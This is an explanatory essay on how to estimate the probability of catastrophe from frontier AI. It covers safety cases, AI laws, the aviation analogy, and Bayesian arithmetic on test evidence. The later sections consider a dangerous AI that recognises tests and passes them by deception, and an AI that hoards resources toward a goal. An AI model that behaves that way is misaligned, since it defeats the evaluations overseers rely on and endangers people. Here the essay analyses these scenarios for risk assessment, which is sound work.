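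Two weeks before the *Guardian* published his call, Tegmark had taken part in the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus. In that document, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) described quantitative risk assessment for AI as "an important open area of research". They wrote that better methods would reduce uncertainty and the need for large safety margins. Tegmark was therefore asking companies for a calculation that researchers did not yet know how to do well. Even a poor estimate would have some value if published, because people could ask a company how it arrived at 1%, and a government could compare that figure with another company's 10%.

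Some researchers have tried to quantify confidence in a safety case instead of the probability of a catastrophe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked on an argument that a model is too weak to help much with cyberattacks. They used language models instead of the usual panel of experts to estimate confidence in the argument's lowest-level claims. The models gave probabilities, then revised them after seeing one another's reasons. The researchers concluded that quantifying confidence is difficult, but that trying to do so can improve the case. Using language models makes the exercise easy to repeat, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

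Doubts about individual claims also add up. If a case needs 20 independent claims to be true, and reviewers are 95% confident of each, the chance that all 20 are true is 36%. A false claim may not lead to disaster, and Ord and colleagues' formula allows for this, but the developer has to estimate how likely disaster would be if a claim were false.

Laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to state a probability of catastrophe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk. It sets numerical thresholds for the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but on likelihood it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety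 frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law that adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The European Union comes closer to requiring a figure. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by following the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for estimates of both the probability and the severity of harm. But these estimates can be qualitative, such as "very low".

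A weak safety case may not stop a developer, either. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complaining that in the third version of its safety policy the company gave up a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

### What safety engineers find missing

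Feakins and colleagues found that the vast majority of safety cases about AI alignment are qualitative. They do not object to qualitative arguments, which safety engineers use too, and they expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI. They criticize developers for usually starting the argument too late. A typical case claims that a finished model is safe to release because nobody found anything wrong with it. In aerospace, an engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and checking how it copes with a bird strike is one step among many.

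Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the model is retired. Developers might, for example, change what a model learns about weapons during training, instead of only testing whether the finished model will discuss them. This could also make the fault tree more reliable, because such a safeguard is less likely to fail for the same reason as the tests. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen, it can't reveal the method, even if it passed every test by deception.

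They also criticise how some cases connect claims to evidence. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly with evidence and leaves out the argument for why that evidence is enough. In a numerical case, that argument would have to explain how to get a probability from a set of test scores.

In conventional risk assessment, engineers combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, so even a negligible chance would be unacceptable. They suggest using the principle from British safety law that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It allows the person responsible to accept the remaining risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

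This only helps if someone gives the catastrophe a finite value, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Suppose a regulator values each life at £2 million and counts only the 8 billion people now alive. A measure that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, which is worth £16 billion. If a few months of extra testing achieved that reduction, a developer could hardly refuse to pay for it. The principle also doesn't set an upper limit on risk by itself. If nobody knows how to reduce the risk below 10%, then 10% is as low as reasonably practicable, and whether to go ahead is a separate question.

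### Why aviation's numbers do not carry over

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argued that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours should inspire AI safety researchers but not serve as their target. AI alignment lacks what makes such a limit meaningful:

- Base rates. Aviation has long records of how often parts and aircraft fail. Nobody has a record of AI takeovers from which to estimate a rate.
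- A list of failure modes. Engineers know many of the ways a wing can break. People are still discovering how an AI can go wrong, and its users or the AI itself may look for new ways.
- Stability. A part of a given design behaves much the same from year to year, whereas developers keep replacing models and people keep finding new uses for them.

Navaie also noted that a capable AI has practically unlimited possible inputs and outputs, so testers can't define the full set of cases in which a failure rate is supposed to hold. The comparison with aviation, if anything, overstates how much aviation relies on numerical limits, since the guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quoted set none for software errors.

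Instead of setting a target, Navaie proposed that the evidence for a safety claim should get stronger as the possible failure gets worse and harder to reverse. He turned this into a code of eight principles for researchers, including independent verification. The code makes the evidence easier to check but does not certify that any system is safe.

In a small pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite any of these could be as high as 28%. One person coded all the papers, so the result is only indicative.

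Navaie's argument is a good reason to reject any figure presented as a measured frequency, but a developer still has to judge how likely a catastrophe is. A company that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it writes down a number. Asking for "stronger evidence for worse failures" doesn't give reviewers a threshold for deciding when the evidence is strong enough.

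### Where the estimate starts

How much evidence a developer needs also depends on how dangerous the AI seemed beforehand. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the danger is so great that talk of small probabilities is irrelevant. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and they approve of society taking justified risks.

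One of their examples is the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. A proof based on a computer's circuit diagram might show that a program can never change a certain memory cell. But an attacker can change it anyway by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs the protected cell electrically. The attack takes place inside a chip, where Yudkowsky once hoped to prove self-modification safe.

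Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence built with anything like present knowledge will predictably kill everyone. They therefore deny that AI is a "tail risk", a small chance of something terrible. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where it would be absurd to discuss faulty seatbelts.

Bayes' rule shows what such a starting estimate requires of a safety case. It multiplies the odds of catastrophe by a ratio that measures the evidence:

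odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | dangerous) / P(evidence | safe).

Lowering an estimated chance of catastrophe from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to one in a million (odds of 1 to 999,999) requires evidence that is about nine million times as likely if the AI is safe as if it is dangerous. Someone who starts at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) needs a ratio of only about 10,000.

| Starting estimate | Evidence needed to reach one in a million | Evidence needed to reach one in 100 million |
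|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 million to 1 | 900 million to 1 |
| 10% | 110,000 to 1 | 11 million to 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 to 1 | 1 million to 1 |

Many people reject the 90% figure. Goertzel answered the "Scary Idea" by saying that a frightening outcome can be possible without being likely, and the same answer applies here. Barrett and Baum's fifth condition would be much less likely to hold if sufficiently intelligent minds become cooperative on their own, as some writers they cite expect. They also cite Omohundro's reply that an AI with a goal as simple as playing chess well could cause a catastrophe by hoarding the world's resources to play better.

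Forecasters have given much lower figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a 2022 tournament in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. AI has since advanced much faster than most of them expected, which is a reason to trust these numbers less. The forecasters also had to allow for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares consider what happens if someone does. A forecaster who thought there was a 5% chance of one being built by 2100, and a 90% chance of extinction if it was, would have answered 4.5%.

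Experience with earlier models gives a developer another reason to start from a lower estimate of risk for its next one. Anthropic argues that its earlier models were trained similarly and did not show severe misalignment. This is a fair argument for a model only slightly more capable than the last, though Anthropic admits that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Earlier models are also much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

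In principle, good evidence could overcome even this disagreement. Suppose a safe AI passes every test, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Every pass halves the odds that the AI is dangerous. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance the AI is dangerous gets below one in a million after 14 passes, and someone who starts at 90% needs only ten more.

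The independence assumption fails for the same reason as in the fault tree. If one in 100 dangerous AIs can recognise every test and pass it, a perfect record on any number of tests can cut the odds of catastrophe by at most a factor of 100. An initial estimate of 90% would fall to about 8%, and an initial estimate of 1% would fall to about one in 10,000. More tests of the same kind would not bring either estimate closer to one in a million.
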